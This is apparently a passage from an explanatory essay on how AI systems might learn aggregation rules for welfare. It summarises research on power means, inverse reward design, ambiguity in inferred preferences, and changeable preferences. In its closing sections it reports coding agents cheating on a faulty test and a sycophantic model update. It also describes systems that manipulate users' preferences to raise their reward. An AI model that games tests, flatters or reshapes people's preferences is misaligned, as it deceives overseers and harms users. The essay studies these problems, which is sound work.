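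A few choices can narrow the range of *p* considerably. For example, an official who gives two people equal weight might have to choose between welfare levels of 9 and 1 and levels of 4 and 4. The unequal option has the higher ordinary mean (*p* = 1), but the equal option has the higher geometric mean (*p* = 0). The options tie when *p* is ½, so an official who chooses 4 and 4 must have a *p* below ½. If the official also prefers 9 and 1 to 3 and 3, *p* must be above 0, because the geometric mean of 9 and 1 is 3.

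Pardeshi and colleagues prove how the amount of data needed grows with the number of people affected, *d*.

| What the decision-maker supplies | If people's weights are known | If the algorithm must also learn the weights |
|---|---|---|
| A welfare score for each policy | Does not depend on *d* | Grows like *d* log *d* |
| A choice between two policies | Grows like log *d* | Grows like *d* log *d* |

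With known weights, doubling the population from one million to two million increases the number of choices needed by only about 5%. If the official might favour some people over others, the number slightly more than doubles. If a share ρ of the choices are random errors, the number needed is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is 4 when a quarter of the choices are wrong and 25 when 40% are.

These guarantees cover only how well the learned rule predicts further decisions of the same sort. That is not enough for optimisation, because two rules can match on every ordinary policy and still differ on the extreme ones that a strong optimiser finds.

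To test their algorithm, Pardeshi and colleagues used estimates of how 18 people involved with an American food charity valued the possible recipients of a donation. The researchers chose a rule for combining these values, generated noisy scores and choices from it, and checked whether the algorithm could recover the rule. Its estimates got closer as they added data and reduced the noise. This shows that the algorithm can find a power mean when somebody is using one, but the experiment didn't test whether real officials do.

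A power mean would not fit the choices of an official who used the median. Suppose she prefers welfare levels of 1, 6 and 6 to 5, 5 and 5, and prefers 4, 4 and 4 to 3, 3 and 20. In both cases she picks the option with the higher median. With equal weights, a power mean can explain the first choice only if *p* is above 2, and the second only if *p* is below −1. The algorithm would still return whichever power mean fitted her choices best. It also needs everyone's welfare under every option as input, and Pardeshi and colleagues warn that the computation could be too demanding to carry out for a whole country.

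### Asking comparison questions

A questioner who can base each question on earlier answers needs to ask far fewer questions. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, apply this idea to losses instead of welfare. They assume that each group's weight is known and look for an exponent of 1 or more. At 1 the rule adds up everyone's losses, and as the exponent approaches infinity it depends only on the largest loss.

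Each question offers two outcomes, such as (9, 1) and (4, 4), whose ranking switches somewhere within the range of exponents that are still possible. The answer rules out roughly half the range, so ten answers narrow it about a thousandfold. The researchers searched until the learned rule's score for any outcome was within 0.0001 of the true rule's. This took ten questions or fewer on average and never more than 25.

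Becquey and colleagues tested the method on four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, and not on people. In a scenario about disaster relief, the result depended on where the search began. All four models ended up close to adding up the losses when the search started from an exponent of 1, but they tended to be more egalitarian when it started from the other extreme. The researchers suggest that the models' answers followed what the first questions seemed to imply. A search that halves the range each time will always end with a precise number, even if the respondent has no stable rule.

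### Whose rule?

People have also given different answers when asked about the rule directly. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) asked 2,068 British adults how valuable it is to raise somebody's life satisfaction by one point on a scale from 0 to 10. A rise from 2 to 3 counted as 100, and respondents gave each higher step a value between 0 and 100. The median answer was 80 for a rise from 4 to 5, 60 for 7 to 8 and 49 for 9 to 10.

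Layard and Oparina summarise the answers by assuming that the value of an extra point is proportional to

$$u^{-\alpha},$$

where *u* is the person's starting level and a higher α means more aversion to inequality. Their estimate of α is 0.48, which corresponds to a power mean with *p* at about ½.

Two policies that cost the same illustrate the result. One raises 1,000 people from 2 to 3, and the other raises 1,500 people from 8 to 9. Using the median answers, the first policy scores higher, by 100,000 to 75,000. Under the formula, anyone with an α below about 0.29 would choose the second. The estimated α was 0.24 for respondents who rated their own lives at 9 and 0.14 for those who answered 10, so the typical respondent in either group would choose the second policy. Among people who rated their lives at 2 or below, α was 0.53.

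The value of α also varied with how much sense respondents said the questions made. It was −0.10 for the 21% who said the questions made no sense at all and 0.61 for those who said they made complete sense.

The type of question may matter even more. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, asked 300 British adults to choose between guaranteed outcomes and gambles. Layard and Oparina compare this survey with their own by setting the value of raising someone's life satisfaction from 2 to 4 at 100. A rise from 8 to 10 is then worth more than 50 in their survey, but only about 2 to 13 in the gambles. Cooper and colleagues found that political views did not explain the differences between their respondents.

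Layard and Oparina resolve the disagreement by taking the median answer, partly because they think the median voter's view should be decisive. This is a reasonable democratic principle, but it brings back the median's main weakness. The median answer would be the same whether 40% of respondents wanted slightly stronger or much stronger protection for the worst-off. Averaging the answers would have other faults, and no survey can settle how to combine them, because its own answers would also need combining.

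### Many goals can explain the same behaviour

Decisions are also ambiguous evidence about values. Suppose a programme could raise Ana's welfare by 4 or Ben's by 2, and officials choose Ana. They may give her welfare more weight than Ben's, the same weight, or less, as long as her weight is more than half of his.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, separated benefits from values in PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme. They estimated how much each household would gain in consumption, health and schooling, then worked out which weights would explain the programme's ranking of households. Indigenous households were more likely to receive help, but they also gained so much more from it that the ranking implied a weight 11.7% lower than for other households. The method requires experimental data on who benefits, and it assigns no value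 to any outcome the analysts leave out.

Even perfect data on benefits would not reveal whether the officials had made mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two things. A reward function *R* gives the value that the person places on each action in each situation. A planner *P* turns those values into behaviour, π, and includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation learns only that

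$$P(R) = \pi.$$

For any reward function at all, some planner satisfies this equation. The table gives four pairs that fit the same behaviour.

| What the person values | How the person plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Ignores all values and behaves this way regardless |
| Doing exactly what they do | Always takes the action they value most |
| Avoiding exactly what they do | Always takes the action they value least |
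| The opposite of what they really value | Reverses all values, then plans as they really do |

An official who closes a clinic in a poor district might therefore be a competent utilitarian, or might care most about the worst-off and have misjudged the effects. The official might also want to maximise suffering but consistently choose actions that work against that goal.

Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. No pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces that behaviour. The first three pairs come close to this limit, since each needs only the behaviour and a short instruction. The fourth is about as simple as the true pair, because reversing two signs adds very little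 code.

The true pair is probably more complex than the first three because it has to describe human biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it.

People still infer one another's goals, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we share assumptions about what people tend to want and the mistakes they tend to make, which we could not have learned from behaviour alone. Pardeshi and colleagues make this kind of assumption when they suppose that officials err at random and, in one version, mostly when two options are nearly equal. That assumption rules out an official who consistently underestimates harm to people she never meets. Developers have to make such assumptions, but they can state them so that others can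 object.

### Preferences that change

A system may identify someone's preferences correctly and then change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and would rate the first one at −100. But seeing it would make him a believer, and he would then rate each further one at 100. Over three steps the ratings total 100, so a system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him.

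Deciding which of Bob's preferences count is a problem of aggregating preferences across time instead of across people. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a flaw in each. The table shows five of the eight answers.

| Which preferences count | What the system does to Bob | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him, if it plans more than two steps ahead | Rewards changing people |
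| Bob's at the end | Converts him, even in a single step | Ignores his earlier objections |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | Would keep an existing believer convinced, even if he began to doubt |
| Bob's now, planning one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Still favours influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
| All of Bob's possible preferences, each of which must rate the plan at least as high as doing nothing | Leaves him alone | May permit nothing except inaction |

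Recommendation algorithms trained to maximise long-run engagement resemble the first row. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to the second row, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when flattery or a show of authority may already have influenced them.

Relying on a person's original wishes can also go wrong. In a case Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original wish pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

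A learned welfare function could create the same incentive. If a system updated its aggregation rule from regular opinion surveys, it could raise its score by persuading the public to care less about inequality. Fixing the rule in advance would remove that incentive but would prevent the system from updating the rule when people changed their minds for good reasons.

### Treating the objective as evidence

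A system can also treat its stated objective as a clue to what its designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a robot whose designer expects it to meet only dirt paths and grass. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass, and doesn't think of lava. A reward function that also penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on the ground she had in mind, so the robot should consider that function as likely to be what she wanted as the one she wrote.

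Write *r* for the stated objective and *r*\* for the intended one. The method assumes that

$$P(r \mid r^*) \propto e^{\beta V(r,\,r^*)}.$$

*V* measures how good the results of pursuing *r* would be, judged by *r*\*, in the situations the designer had in mind. A higher β means designers are better at writing objectives. The robot uses this formula to infer what the designer probably meant from what she wrote.

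Suppose a department tells an AI system to raise median welfare. If the department was thinking of ordinary policies that raise the mean, median and minimum together, the instruction would have worked whichever of the three it wanted to raise. The system might then treat the three aims as equally likely. The table compares two ways of dividing 30 units of welfare among five people.

| Plan | Mean | Median | Minimum | Average, equal weights | Average, 60% on the median |
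|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0, 0, 10, 10, 10 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

With equal weights, the system avoids sacrificing two people. If the median has weight *m* and the other two readings share the rest, the second plan scores 3 + 7*m* and beats the first once *m* is above 3/7, or about 43%. Starting from equal weights, the system would only have to learn that people who mean the median are more than one and a half times as likely to write "median" as people who mean something else.

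The margin is even smaller in the earlier example of 101 people at level 10. Leaving 50 of them with nothing gives a mean of 10, a median of 19.8 and a minimum of 0, which average 9.93, while equality scores 10. Raising the median's weight from a third to 34% would reverse the choice.

Averaging over the three readings is the same as adopting one new aggregation rule. For five people, this rule gives a weight of 0.4 to the worst-off person, 0.4 to the middle person and about 0.07 to each of the others. The second-worst-off person can therefore lose out to the middle person. If the levels are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the system would take 2 units from the person at 4 and give them to the person at 6, because this raises the average of the three readings from 4.7 to 5.3.

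Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reject averaging for a related reason, that it discards the system's uncertainty. Their robot judges each plan by its worst result under any likely intention. In simulations, it reliably avoided lava when it could sense the terrain directly, but less reliably when it depended on a classifier trained without examples of lava. The method would also make the robot avoid unexpected benefits, such as a pot of gold.

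For the department's instruction, this cautious approach amounts to maximising the minimum, a rule already discussed, because the minimum can never exceed the mean or the median. The system would protect the two people at the bottom, but might spend nearly everything on somebody who is very hard to help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the result depends on the reference point for each score. If the system scores every reading as a change from the present, any plan that lowers the score on even one reading ranks below doing nothing.

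Neither approach helps if the right intention is missing from the list. If the list contains only the mean and the median, the sacrifice wins by 8 to 6 on average. Asking the designer is often better than guessing. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) have the system ask its designer to choose between reward functions, picking the questions it would learn most from. This substantially outperformed the original method in their tests.

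### When the objective gives no verdict

A complete ranking learned from people is still subject to the impossibility theorems described earlier, so Eckersley proposes an objective that can leave some plans unranked. For example, a system could count one plan as better than another only if its mean, median and minimum welfare are all higher. It would not rank the two plans above, since the sacrifice gives a higher median and equality gives a higher minimum.

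An objective can't escape a theorem that ranks populations in a circle by leaving only one comparison open, because the other comparisons together would settle it. Eckersley proves that at least two must stay open. He also considers objectives that give a probability that one outcome is better than another. The earlier argument that began with ten people at 100 has four links, so whatever probabilities are chosen, at least one of its principles has at least a 25% chance of being violated.

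Eckersley lists several things a system might do when it has no verdict, and admits that none is ideal:

- **Do nothing.** This is safest when the present is tolerable and delay costs little, but it favours whoever benefits from the present arrangement.
- **Ask a person.** This works for rare, important decisions, but the person may be just as torn.
- **Choose at random.** No principle then loses every time, although someone still bears the result.
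- **Search for a clearly better option, or do more research.** Either may take time that the people affected don't have.
- **Treat the options as equally good.** This can lead the system to accept a loss in two steps.

The last option is dangerous if the system treats plans it can't rank as ties. Suppose A is the equal plan, B is the sacrifice, and C gives everyone 5. A is better than C on all three readings. But the system can't rank A against B, and it can't rank B against C because C has a higher minimum and a lower mean. It may therefore swap A for B and then B for C, which leaves everyone worse off than under A. A system that leaves comparisons open needs to keep track of the options it has already given up.

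A system that assigns probabilities could act only when the leading option is ahead by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. This seems the best default for large, irreversible decisions about welfare. It still depends on someone being available to answer and on the probabilities being roughly right.

### Knowing what is meant and acting on it

A capable language model may not need these methods to interpret an ordinary instruction. If asked why a department wants to raise the median, it would probably explain that the aim is to help ordinary households, and that leaving two people in five with nothing would defeat the purpose. Older systems lacked this background knowledge, so the robot that drives into lava is a poor guide to how a language model would interpret its instructions.

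Some recent behaviour by agents supports this view. In the first of Vaid's experiments with a faulty programming test, few agents working alone cheated. The rest acted on the purpose of the task, even though cheating would have scored better on the literal measure.

But a system can understand a purpose and still not act on it. Vaid's agents cheated far more often when one added sentence made passing the tests look like the real goal. The sycophantic GPT-4o update presumably understood helpfulness as well as the previous version did, but its training had rewarded different answers.

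General ability did not ensure good allocation either. In the 2025 tests by Shi and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 shared first place in users' ratings of chatbots but came 19th and 13th out of 20 as allocators. The best allocator ranked 25th in the user ratings. Becquey and colleagues found that a model's answers depended on the starting point, which also counts against simply asking a model for its view of fairness. This evidence is indirect, because neither study tested whether models understood the purpose of an instruction such as "raise the median", and the models in both are now old.

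A model's understanding is more useful for finding the questions that people need to answer. The model could list the plausible meanings of "raise the median", search for policies whose ranking depends on which meaning is used, and generate questions for the department, such as whether it would accept five people at 0, 0, 10, 10 and 10 instead of all five at 6. Whether the model then optimises for the department's answer depends on what its training rewarded.
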